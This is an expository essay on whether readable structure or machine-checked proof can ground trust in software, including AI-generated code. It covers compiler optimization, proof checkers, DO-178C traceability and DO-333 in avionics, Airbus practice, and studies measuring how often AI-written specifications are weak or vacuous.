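# Verified correctness and structural legibility as grounds for trusting AI systems

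## Trusting software by reading it or by proving it

Software assurance is the work of establishing that a program does what it should before people depend on it. The assessor, who accepts or refuses the program, almost always has test results, which come from running the program on sample inputs and comparing its answers with the expected ones. Tests cover only the inputs tried. For more confidence, an assessor can read the program and match its parts to the customer's requirements, or rely on a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets them.

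Until recently, people seldom had to choose between reading software and proving it correct, because proofs took so much work. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) reports that verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. Reading was slow too, but people could roughly keep up with the code other people wrote.

AI is changing both ways of trusting software, reading the code and proving it correct. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and the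 gain in coding did not fully turn into more finished software. Proofs, meanwhile, have become faster to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken a specialist several months by hand.

### One small program

Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, such as C. A processor runs object code, a sequence of simple machine instructions such as adding two numbers or jumping back if two numbers differ. A compiler translates source code into object code. Most compilers also optimize, rearranging or replacing instructions so that the program runs faster or uses less memory while giving the same answers.

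Godbolt (2025), in *When compilers surprise you*, shows how far the rearranging can go. The example is a function that adds up the whole numbers below a given value. In C it looks roughly like this:

```
int sum(int value) {
    int result = 0;
    for (int x = 0; x < value; ++x)
        result += x;
    return result;
}
```

Godbolt gave two widely used compilers, GCC and Clang, a function that adds up the whole numbers below a given value. For the value 5, it adds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and returns 10. GCC's object code still contains a loop, but each pass adds two numbers, x and x + 1, as the single value 2x + 1. The loop has four instructions, and a reader who knows this trick can account for all of them. One does the adding, one increases x by two, one compares x with the limit, and one jumps back.

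Clang's object code has no loop. After a check that the value v is positive, it computes

v + (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 − 1

and returns. Multiplied out, this is v(v − 1)/2, the school formula for the sum. GCC's version takes longer as v grows, and Clang's takes the same short time for any v.

Godbolt has worked with compilers for more than twenty years and still found it "not at all obvious" what Clang's instructions were doing. Some algebra showed what they did, but not why Clang emits this exact sequence when a simpler one exists. Godbolt guesses that it has to do with overflow and the way Clang tracks loop variables, but he isn't sure.

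An *artifact* is whatever the assessor must accept or refuse, such as a source program, an executable, a chip design or a trained network. An artifact has *structural legibility* if a person can inspect it and match its parts to the design or source it came from, as with GCC's loop. An *opaque artifact* is one whose parts a competent person cannot match to its purpose in the time available. The time limit matters because an expert worked out Clang's seven-instruction version, but nobody will do the same for a program with millions of instructions.

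### What a proof is, and why its author does not matter

Proving an artifact correct requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the artifact must do. For the small function, the specification could be "for every whole number v from 0 upwards, return v(v − 1)/2". Specifications can also be partial. *Intent Formalization* (2026) places them on a scale from single tests, such as "for 5, return 10", to complete descriptions of the wanted behavior.

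A *formal proof* is a chain of statements in an exact language, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The central statement about the loop is that result equals x(x − 1)/2 at the start of every pass. Before the first pass, x and result are both 0, so the equation holds. If it holds before some pass, that pass adds x to result, and x(x − 1)/2 + x equals (x + 1)x/2, which is the same formula with x + 1 in place of x. The loop stops when x reaches v, so the proof shows, without any tests, that the function returns v(v − 1)/2 for every v.

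The argument above has a gap that shows what formal proof adds. On ordinary machines, a C integer of this type has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. For v = 65,536 the sum is 2,147,450,880, which fits. For v = 65,537 the sum is too large, and C then gives no guarantee about the result. A proof tool that models C's integers correctly would therefore reject the argument until somebody added the condition that v is at most 65,536. Most people reading the loop would miss this, as would tests with small numbers.

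The refusing is the job of a *proof checker*, a program that accepts or rejects a formal proof step by step. Checking is much easier than finding. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Take four demands on two yes-or-no quantities x and y:

- x or y
- x or not y
- not x or y
- not x or not y

A solver, a program that searches for values meeting such demands, reports that no values meet all four. That report alone gives a reader nothing to check, and on problems of realistic size the search behind it can be enormous. But the solver can also output a proof. If x were false, the first demand would require y and the second would forbid it, so x must be true. But if x is true, the third demand requires y and the fourth forbids it, so no values meet all four. A checker can confirm that these two steps follow without doing any search, whether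 they came from a mathematician, a faulty solver or a language model's guess.

A proof system meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small program can check its proofs. Logicians named the criterion after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built an early proof checker in 1967. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to the checker inside the proof language Lean, explains that a person who wants to believe a result needs to rely only on the comparatively small program that checks the proof, however complicated the procedure that found it. Lean's checker is small enough that outsiders have written their own versions and compared the results. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, which are meant to trick the user. It recommends a stricter check using several independently written checkers, which doesn't require investigating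 who or what produced the proof.

*Verified correctness* is a machine-checked proof that an artifact meets its specification under stated assumptions. Anyone who relies on the proof must still trust the checker, the assumptions and the specification.

### What each ground establishes

A proof about the sum function covers all 65,537 permitted values, from 0 to 65,536, which reading cannot do. The same specification works for both GCC's loop and Clang's formula. An assessor who has a proof for Clang's instructions can know that they return the right number without understanding them.

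The proof shows only that the function's result matches the specification. Suppose the customer asked for "the sum of the numbers up to 5" and meant to include the 5. The answer should be 15, but the function returns 10, and the proof still succeeds because the specification, v(v − 1)/2, also gives 10. Someone who reads the source with the customer's purpose in mind has a fair chance of noticing the `<` sign and asking whether it should be `<=`.

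The specification also covers only the returned number. A version that secretly copied each input to a file would satisfy it, as would one that took a year to answer. A person who matched the object code to the source would find the copying at once, because no source line accounts for those instructions. The particular strength of reading for structure is that it can reveal parts nobody asked for, including parts nobody thought to forbid.

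Such mistakes happen in practice. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and a proof tool checked. The software met all 49,280 proof obligations. One component handled SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, and the agent had swapped two fields in the formula that derives the session keys. The component passed every proof, and its opening exchange with another computer appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet came out wrong. For this component, the agents had proved only that the code could not crash from errors such as overflow or bad memory access. No one had specified the order of the fields as a property to prove. The case therefore shows the danger of an incomplete specification more than a weakness in proof. It isn't strong evidence for reading either, because a reviewer with the SSH standard open could have seen the swap,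 but a test against an independent implementation caught it.

### Three things people mean by trusting AI's output

Discussions of AI and software assurance often run together three kinds of artifact that give an assessor quite different problems.

AI-written code is mostly ordinary source code, and people can read any given page of it. Philipp found the agents' security code untidy but reviewable, with logic copied from place to place where a programmer would have written it once. Review is difficult because there is so much code, and because it may reach the reviewer without any person having understood it first.

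Artifacts optimized by AI or by automated search are hard to read even in small amounts. Clang's formula is a mild example from a conventional compiler. In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, Hickey (2026) wants to go much further and have AI agents write code with the loops already unrolled and the data arranged to suit the processor's memory, in a language that people would never edit or review for style. But such artifacts often come with a readable original. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, points out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification for a fast one. In the example above, the C loop would be the specification, and the proof would show that Clang's seven instructions match it.

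A trained network has neither advantage. It consists of numbers, often billions of them, that a training procedure adjusted until the outputs fitted a set of examples. If someone trained a network on pairs of values and sums, a reader would find no loop or formula in its numbers, and it might well answer 10.02 for 5. For the tasks that networks usually perform, there is often no exact formula like v(v − 1)/2 to check their outputs against. For example, nobody has an exact definition of a picture that contains a pedestrian.

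A proof that a language model's code meets its specification is a reason to accept the code, but it is not evidence about the model. Trust in the code is easily confused with trust in the model because the language models that write code are themselves trained networks. Doubts about the model are also no objection to a sound proof of the right specification.

### Who holds what

Some hold that proof should replace human review of code. Hickey goes furthest, proposing a workflow called "Zero Human Code Review" in which engineers would read a specification of perhaps 25 lines instead of 5,000 lines of generated code, which they would treat as an "opaque build artifact". Kleppmann and de Moura argue along similar lines, and Kleppmann compares this to the way programmers already ignore the machine code their compilers produce. Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes a working system in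 which people review specifications but never the generated code or proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one researcher directed AI agents all the way from application code to a processor design sent for manufacture, and that no human reviewed any proof or wrote any of the chip code.

Others would keep readable structure mandatory. Aviation authorities have long asked for a match between source and object code in the most critical airborne software. LLVM, the project that includes Clang, has an *AI Tool Use Policy* that requires contributors to read and review all AI-generated code before asking anyone else to look at it, and to be able to answer questions about it. The reasons given go beyond correctness and include reviewers' scarce time and the training of newcomers, though the policy also counts a machine-generated proof as a strong signal in a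 contribution's favor. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) raised an older doubt about proof. It argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by retelling, using and reworking its proof, and that formal verifications of programs can never earn belief that way because they are unreadable. It did not claim that reading code was sufficient.

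A middle position holds that software needs both proof and legibility, for different purposes. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (July 2026), Philipp lets the proof tool decide whether code meets its specification, regardless of who wrote the code, but holds engineers accountable for the code and requires that they be able to read and explain it. Philipp's paper on zero trust, published that November, supports a different camp. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) values proof because it makes explicit the limits of what people know, since a proof depends on a property, a model, assumptions, and a match between the thing proved and the system in use. The technical publisher O'Reilly treats the dispute as a question of which decisions require human comprehension and which ones people can leave to inspection of the system as a whole.

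### The assessor's questions

To do that sorting for a particular artifact, an assessor has to start with the object code, since that is what will run. Can people trace each piece of it to a source line and a requirement, and what errors does the tracing catch? If a proof is to replace some of that work, what exactly should it prove, and how can anyone tell whether the specification matches the intention? Has anyone proved that the compiler preserves the meaning of every program it accepts, or, failing that, can a separate tool check each translation? When AI has written both the code and the proof, is the proof checker's verdict enough to accept them? What must be true of the checker, the hardware and the surrounding unproved code for that verdict to be reliable? How much of this applies to a neural network, which has no source to trace? Which parts must people still be able to read once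 the proofs are complete, so that they can repair the system, investigate its failures and take responsibility for it? The assessor needs these answers to judge whether the proof is enough for this artifact and this use.

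## How avionics software is traced from source code to object code

Since 1992, developers of the most critical airborne software have had to account for their object code under DO-178, a standard for developing and checking airborne software. The American body RTCA publishes it, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes an equivalent, ED-12. The 1992 edition was DO-178B, and the current one, DO-178C, dates from December 2011. Both rely on *traceability*, a recorded link from each piece of an artifact to the requirement or source statement that accounts for it. Most of these links connect things that people wrote. Linking source code to object code is harder, because a compiler generates the object code and people may never have read it.

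### Test coverage

DO-178C sorts software into five levels according to how much harm its failure could do. Level A, the strictest, is for software such as flight control, whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety. At Levels A to C, developers write tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program the tests exercised.

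Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a Boeing study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain why tests of the requirements are not enough. These tests fail when a requirement has no code, but they do not check for code that has no requirement. Measuring coverage can reveal such code by showing that no test ran it, but it cannot reveal extra code that the tests do run. For example, if a compiler added instructions that copied every input to a file, every test would run them and the measurement would show nothing wrong.

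The required coverage depends on the software's level. Level C software needs tests that run every statement. For Level B, the tests must also make every decision, such as the expression in an `if` statement, come out both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

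Suppose the software may reverse an engine's thrust only if the left or the right wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. With A, B and C for the three conditions, the decision is (A or B) and C. Two tests can make it come out true once and false once. MC/DC needs at least four:

| Test | A: left wheels down | B: right wheels down | C: lever pulled | Reverse thrust allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
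| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different results, so A matters. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 for C. If a programmer had forgotten B, test 3 would expose the mistake.

### What the rule asks for

Developers can do all of this on the source code, but the aircraft runs object code. Paragraph 6.4.4.2.b of DO-178C lets developers measure coverage on either. At Level A, if a compiler or another tool has added code that they cannot trace directly to source statements, they should do additional verification to "establish the correctness of such generated code sequences". A note defines such code as having "branches or side effects that are not immediately apparent" from the source, which would include hidden copying.

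The rule therefore does not forbid untraceable code, and it does not forbid optimization. The standard's own example of untraceable code is a useful safety measure, the array-bounds check. Suppose a table has ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, and a source statement reads entry i. Some compilers insert a check before the read:

```
source code:   y = table[i]

object code:   compare i with 9
               if i is larger, jump to the error routine
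               load entry i into y
```

A single test with i = 3 runs the whole source statement but never takes the error jump. In *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9*, a paper from the testing-tool vendor LDRA, Morton says developers have to identify the added code and verify its form and function by review, analysis or test. For the bounds check, they would confirm that the limit is 9 and that the comparison uses i. They don't have to trigger the error jump. Morton prefers a design in which i can never exceed 9, so that the jump can never run.

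DO-178B stated this duty in its main text but not in the annex tables that list a project's objectives, and some companies resisted it. DO-178C added it to the tables as objective 9 of Table A-7 (A7-9). According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the committee wanted to improve the guidance "without raising the bar". LDRA's *Source code to object code traceability* still prints the older wording as the text of DO-178C.

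Regulators have kept this guidance. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) remains active and recognizes DO-178C as one acceptable way, but not the only one, to show that software meets the regulations. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* does the same in Europe. EUROCAE's *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards*, a training page updated in October 2026, still advertises a course on the 2011 edition. A planning list from the FAA (2025) includes a possible successor to the 2017 circular, but links it to a document on off-the-shelf and open-source software, not to tracing.

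### Finding the code that the compiler added

Verifying a bounds check is easy once somebody knows it is there. Finding every such addition in a large program is the harder part.

Most developers write small sample programs containing the constructs that the application uses, such as loops and nested decisions, compile them with the project's settings, and examine the resulting object code. They agree on the constructs with the certification authority. They also check which libraries end up in the final program, in case one was included unintentionally.

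AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) is a thorough example. AdaCore sells a compiler for Ada, a programming language common in avionics. Its engineers went through the Ada reference manual, wrote 344 code samples, and inspected the assembly code for each one. Assembly code is a readable form of object code with one line per instruction. The engineers looked especially for unexpected jumps and calls to outside routines, since these make coverage measured on the source misleading.

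One sample computes `A rem B`, the remainder when A is divided by B. The source has no branch, but the object code checks whether B is −1 and, if so, returns 0 without dividing. The compiler adds this check because dividing the most negative integer by −1 gives a result one too large to store. AdaCore wrote four requirements for the added code and six tests, including one for that case, and confirmed that the tests ran all eight instructions. The study contains 48 such verifications, for operations including shifts and array assignments, and none found a deviation from the expected behavior.

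The tracing found many additions but no errors. This is evidence that the compiler works well, but it gives little indication of how many errors tracing would catch in a worse one.

AdaCore also used "traceable" loosely in this study, counting object code as traceable if its structure matched the source well enough for source coverage to be valid. It compiled the code with moderate optimization. In one sample with two nested loops, the source adds two numbers to a total on every pass through the inner loop. The object code computes the inner loop's whole contribution beforehand with one multiplication, and keeps an inner loop that only counts. AdaCore accepted this as equivalent to the constructs it had studied separately. No unexpected branch had appeared, but the purpose of the remaining inner loop would be unclear to anyone matching the code line by line.

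Morton names two weaknesses of sampling. First, the results hold only for one compiler with one set of options, so companies use them as an argument against updating it, even when there are good reasons to update. AdaCore's results, for instance, cover version 7.4.3 for one type of processor, with the language's run-time checks switched off. Second, sampling assumes that the compiler translates a construct in the real program as it did in the sample. AdaCore included 11 samples that combined constructs and found no new kind of untraceable code in them, but a real program contains far more combinations.

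CAST-12, a position paper that an international group of certification authorities completed in 2002, describes a manual review of the complete program, which avoids the guesswork. Developers compare the source with the assembly listing and look for anything the compiler added, and the authority then examines their results and some of the code. Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, noted in 2014 that the paper was no longer publicly available, and LDRA calls it "defunct". AdaCore still used it as a guideline in 2016.

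Full review is laborious. *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*, by Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, describes conditions at Airbus in 2011. A team there had to code and verify a program of a million lines in a few days, which is too little time for anyone to read the assembly code.

LDRA adds that reviewers may miss code that the compiler has removed. A C compiler may change a program in any way that leaves its observable behavior the same. Under the rules of C, memory never becomes corrupted, so the compiler may delete a check for corrupted memory. LDRA recommends its own product, which measures coverage of the object code. Coverage alone may not solve this problem, though, because deleted instructions cannot show up as untested.

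Measuring coverage on object code does expose additions, because an untested addition appears as an instruction that no test ran. LDRA shows a small C function for which one call covers all of the source but leaves parts of the object code unexercised, even with optimization off. The trouble is that object code no longer contains decisions such as (A or B) and C. It contains a series of jumps. The processor checks A and, if A is true, goes straight to C. Otherwise it checks B first. Three tests are enough to send every jump both ways:

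- A and B both false, so the result is false and C goes unchecked
- A false, B true and C false, so the result is false
- A and C both true, so the result is true and B goes unchecked

These tests never show that B matters. If B were missing from the decision, all three results would stay the same.

Chilenski and Kurtz compared the faults detected by tests that met MC/DC with those detected by tests that covered every branch of the object code. They planted faults in decisions by swapping "and" with "or", negating parts and moving parentheses. For decisions with three conditions, the MC/DC tests detected every fault. The branch tests detected 96% on average, but about 2% of the sets of branch tests detected only 71%. With four conditions, the average for branch tests fell to 93%.

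Rapita Systems concludes that Level A software always needs some analysis of both source code and object code. A developer who measures coverage on the source must still analyze the code the compiler adds, while one who measures it on the object code must relate the results to the decisions in the source and may need further MC/DC tests. Compilers for object-oriented languages add much more code, so for these languages Chilenski and Kurtz wanted Levels B and C also to require either coverage measurements on both source and object code or tracing between the two. In one of their Java examples, the compiler copied a block of cleanup code to several places, and one of the copies could never run. DO-178C nevertheless kept the requirement at Level A only.

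Software can also do the matching. Rtt-Sto, a tool suite introduced in 2015, compares the flow graphs of the source and object code. A flow graph represents blocks of code as points and the possible jumps between them as arrows. The tool tries to prove that the two graphs have the same shape, then analyzes how each block uses memory. Engineers used it on Level A software, where it greatly reduced the manual work, and the certification authorities accepted the process. The proof is about structure, so it works only if the compiler preserves that structure. Clang's version of the sum function, which has no loop, would fail the comparison even though it returns the right answers.

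### Airbus's tested patterns

Airbus engineers avoided most of this searching by keeping the compiler predictable. They specify the flight control laws as diagrams called sheets, made of standard symbols for operations such as addition, filtering and delay. A code generator turns each sheet into C by writing out the code for its symbols one after another. A realistic case study in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012) had about 3,600 sheets, the equivalent of a whole flight control program, but a library of only 145 symbols. The shortest symbols had fewer than 10 lines of code and the longest more than 100.

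Airbus built the code generator itself and put it through *tool qualification*, the process by which a regulator lets a tool's result stand in for a check that would otherwise be done separately. The compiler was a commercial product whose inner workings Airbus did not know, so qualifying it was not practical. Somebody had to verify its output instead, and the procedure was as follows:

1. Switch off the compiler's optimizations, so that it translates each symbol into one of a few fixed patterns of instructions wherever the symbol occurs.
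2. Test each pattern once, to the coverage that Level A requires.
3. After compiling the program, check that every compiled symbol matches a tested pattern.

Further tests on the actual flight computer check that the parts work together. The generated code is only a sequence of tested patterns, so the tests of 145 symbols apply to all 3,600 sheets. The library also changes much less often than the application, which makes it practical to test its patterns thoroughly.

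A symbol that adds two floating-point numbers shows how the method works and how it breaks. Without optimization, it compiles to four instructions:

```
lfd  f3, 8(r1)      load the first number from memory
lfd  f4, 16(r1)     load the second number from memory
fadd f5, f4, f3     add them
stfd f5, 24(r1)     store the result in memory
```

Here f3, f4 and f5 are registers, the small number of very fast storage places inside the processor. Often the symbols just before this one have computed its inputs, and a symbol soon after it will use the result. The loads and the store are then wasted effort, since the numbers could simply stay in registers. An optimizing compiler leaves them there, and only one instruction remains:

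```
fadd f5, f4, f3     add them
```

The shorter version is no harder to read, and it adds no branch or side effect that would be untraceable under DO-178C. But it breaks the pattern matching, because it is only one of many versions the compiler could produce. If one input still has to come from memory, the compiler keeps its load. If the registers are full, it may keep the store too. Since the compiler can keep or remove each of the two loads and the store, there are already eight patterns, and the choice of registers adds more. The neighboring symbols determine which pattern appears, so nobody can test every pattern beforehand, and testing the whole program after every compilation would take too long.

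Optimization can also make it unclear where one symbol ends and the next begins. In an example from the 2012 paper, an optimizing compiler translated two copies of a symbol that looks up a value in a table. The first copy took seven instructions and the second only three, because the second reused results that the first had computed. Those three instructions do not work on their own, so it makes little sense to test them as a separate pattern.

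### What the fixed patterns buy, and their price

Fixed patterns let a few tests count for a whole program, and they also reduce the work of inspection. People have to understand the patterns for 145 symbols, and a program can do the rest of the comparison. This makes the structure of the object code legible on a scale that people can manage, even though nobody reads all of it.

The patterns also help with timing. Flight control software must finish each task within its time slot, so Airbus needs the *worst-case execution time*, a proved upper bound on how long a piece of code can run. On older, simpler processors, engineers could add up the worst-case times of small pieces of code. On a modern processor, the time an instruction takes depends on what ran before it and on which data are already in fast memory. Airbus therefore uses a tool called a³ to calculate the bound from the executable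 and a detailed model of the processor.

Sometimes a³ needs information from the developer. The table-lookup symbol converts a floating-point number into a whole number i and reads entry i. A developer may know that i always lies between 0 and 9, but a³ cannot derive this range from the floating-point calculation. Its analysis must then allow for a read from any address in memory, and the bound becomes far too high or disappears. The developer can supply the range as an annotation, but has to attach it to a particular instruction and register. In the unoptimized code, the instruction always comes 20 bytes after a marker at the start of the pattern, and i is in register r31, so a simple program can annotate every copy of the symbol. Optimization can move the instruction and put i in a different register.

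Airbus accepts slower, larger code so that it can keep its patterns. When Bedin França and colleagues fully optimized their 2011 prototype with the ordinary compiler, its worst-case execution time fell by 18.4% and its code shrank by 38%. A faster processor is not an easy remedy, because the choice of processor also depends on weight, power consumption and how well engineers can predict its timing. Whenever the symbol library changes, engineers also have to work out again which patterns can occur and where the annotations belong.

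The Airbus engineers wanted to regain some of the speed. In the same experiments, CompCert, an optimizing compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, recovered much of it. But using CompCert for real aircraft would mean giving up the fixed patterns, so the engineers would need a new argument for why tests of one pattern hold for all the others. They proposed to base that argument on the compiler's proof.

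## Writing and checking the specification

A proof covers only what its specification states, so people who rely on proof review the specification instead of the code. The specification of a single function usually has two parts. The *precondition* states which inputs the function must handle, and the *postcondition* states which outputs are acceptable for each of those inputs. Programmers call the pair the function's contract.

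### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a customer wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers from smallest to largest, and somebody writes the postcondition "the output is in order". More exactly, no number in the output is larger than the one after it. This program satisfies the contract:

```
sort(a):
    return []
```

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An empty list has no neighboring numbers to be out of order, so a proof tool will accept the program for every input. This gap is easy to miss. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay about the guesswork in AI coding, recommends testing general properties on thousands of random inputs, but its sample property for a sorting function checks only the order, so the same program would pass.

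The specification also has to connect the output to the input. The table shows six possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3] and which conditions each one satisfies.

| Output | In order | Same length as input | Same values as input | Each value as often as in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no | no | no |
| [0, 0, 0] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [1, 3] | yes | no | yes | no |
| [1, 1, 3] | yes | yes | yes | no |
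| [3, 1, 3] | no | yes | yes | yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Requiring the same length excludes the empty list but allows [0, 0, 0]. Also requiring the same values still allows [1, 1, 3], where a 1 has replaced a 3. The missing condition is that each value occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input. Together with the ordering requirement, this leaves only one possible output for any input, because the smallest value comes first, as many times as the input contains it, then the next smallest, and so on.

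*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) names these differences. A specification is *strong* if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and *weak* if it allows more than one for some input. It is *vacuous* if no input satisfies the precondition. For example, if the sorting function had to work only for lists with fewer than zero entries, any program would satisfy its contract. Other researchers also use "vacuous" for a postcondition that every output satisfies.

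A strong specification can still be wrong. "From largest to smallest" also allows only one output, but this customer would reject it. A weak specification can be what a customer wants, since someone who sorts personnel records by age may not care which of two 40-year-olds comes first.

### What DO-333 requires in place of tests

DO-178C has a supplement called DO-333 that lets developers replace some tests with proofs. A proof doesn't run the code, so it gives no coverage measurement to reveal code without a requirement. DO-333 sets four objectives instead, which Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain using experience from Airbus and Dassault Aviation:

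- Every requirement is fully covered by proof, and developers have justified each assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- The set of requirements is complete. There is a required output for every input condition, and there are stated input conditions for every output. The earlier specification of the sum function gave no result for negative numbers, so it would be incomplete if the function could receive one.
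- The code has no unintended data flow, so each output depends only on the inputs that the design names. A sum function that also read the clock would fail.
- The program contains no extraneous code, which is code that no requirement accounts for.

Proof helps least with extraneous code. Suppose the sum function contained a block that runs only when v is both negative and positive. The block could never run or change the result, so every proof would still succeed. DO-333 states that developers should look for such code by "review or analysis (other than formal)". Moy and Ledinot explain that computability theory implies any practical formal tool will miss some extraneous code, and DO-178C does not accept tools that miss cases. The other three objectives make the search easier, because what remains is mostly code that can never run, but someone still has to inspect the program after every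 proof has succeeded.

People also have to judge whether the requirements are complete. A tool can check that the listed cases cover all inputs without overlapping, but no formal method can find every requirement that somebody forgot to write. In 2010, while the supplement was still a draft, Brown, Delseny and colleagues wrote in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* that developers who could not demonstrate completeness would have to go back to measuring structural coverage. The draft also required a review whenever somebody translated an informal requirement into formal notation, to confirm that the formal version was faithful and no more permissive. For the sorting function, this review should catch the missing condition.

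Engineers usually prove properties of source code, but the aircraft runs object code. DO-333 therefore also requires them to show *property preservation*, meaning that a property proved on the source code still holds in the object code. One way is to show that the compiler always preserves the meaning of programs, as has been proved for the CompCert compiler. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, saw no reasonable way to gain such confidence in the compiler and proposed a method based on tests. It uses SPARK, a version of Ada with proof tools, which can compile contracts into checks that run with the program. Developers run their integration tests, which exercise the parts together, with these checks switched on. If the compiler had broken a proved property, a check would very probably fail. They then repeat the tests without the checks and compare the outputs,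 in case the checks affected the compilation. The tests give evidence only about the inputs tried, so property preservation is less certain than the source-code proof.

The method of proof must also use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, and its analysis must never report a property as true when it may be false. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) confirms that the objective for the method also applies to proofs used to verify object code.

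Companies were slow to use the supplement. Moy reported in 2017 that no certification project had yet acknowledged using it, and blamed a lack of agreement on how to apply it. NASA had already commissioned worked examples. The resulting report, Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies*, applied three kinds of formal method to one flight guidance system.

### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus had started earlier. It used proof in place of unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time, for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M. The older DO-178B did not provide for this, so Airbus agreed it with the certification authorities as an alternative method. Moy and Ledinot describe the procedure, called *unit proof*, in three steps:

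1. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements as contracts in formal logic, and states which data may flow from inputs to outputs. Low-level requirements are those detailed enough to write code from.
2. An engineer writes the code in C.
3. An engineer gives each C function and its contract to a proof tool, which tries to prove that the function satisfies the contract.

In the third step, the tool also extracts the flow of data and control from the C code, and the engineer compares this flow with the design. When the tool finishes, the engineer analyzes the results of the proof attempt.

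Unit proof replaced manual tests with normal and abnormal inputs, but not the checks for run-time errors. People still wrote the contracts and reviewed them to make sure that every output had a specified value under every condition. An independent reviewer checked the source code for parts that could never run. Engineers also analyzed the object code and the effects of the compiler options to show that properties proved of the source code still held for the object code. The high-level requirements remained informal, so Airbus still tested how the parts worked together, including their timing and use of the hardware.

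Even with these extra tasks, unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier. Moy and Ledinot don't say how much effort Airbus saved. Dassault used proof experimentally to check how flight control software handled abnormal inputs. The setup took roughly a month of one person's work, and each later release saved about a month. Those proofs replaced manual analysis, not tests, so Dassault's savings are weak evidence of what Airbus saved.

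### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Engineers at Airbus wrote each contract from a design they knew. But an AI system may write the contract, the code and the proof together, and a weaker contract makes the proof easier. A successful proof is therefore a poor measure of the specification's quality.

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,081 AI-written files that Verus, a proof tool for the Rust language, had accepted. They checked whether each contract was vacuous, tried it on examples, and compared it with a reference contract. Only 42.3% of the files passed all three checks. One contract, for a function that should return a shortest list from a collection, fixed the length of the result but did not require the result to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9]. Only about 1.5% of the files had completely empty contracts.

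The 42.3% figure overstates how bad the specifications are. More than half of the flagged files failed only because Verus could not prove that their contract matched the reference, which it may fail to do even when they match. About 24% of all accepted files had stronger evidence against them, either a counterexample or a proof that the contract was vacuous. The study's models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, were also old by 2026.

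Newer models do better on small, self-contained problems, but results vary widely. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on turning 581 programming-contest problems into specifications. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% right, two other leading models got 51.1% and 57.8%, and three open-weight models got between 21.5% and 25.5%. Difficulty solving the problems does not explain most of the failures, since GPT-5.3 Codex wrote correct Python programs for 153 of 187 problems it had specified wrongly.

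*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts, tests and revises a specification before writing any code. On 188 problems, 183 specifications (about 97%) matched the description or were defensible readings of it. The range from 21.5% to 97% reflects differences in the problems and scoring as well as the models, so no single error rate applies to AI-written specifications in general.

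Real software is harder to specify because a request may affect several functions. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. When the model had to specify the requested change, about 56% of its specifications passed an audit by three AI reviewers. The contracts for individual functions were mostly sound. The usual fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification left some of the functions involved unconstrained.

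In the same experiment, the model resolved 85.0% of the issues without a specification and 95.1% when given a correct one, although part of that gain came from learning which functions to change. The model did no better when it wrote its own specification first.

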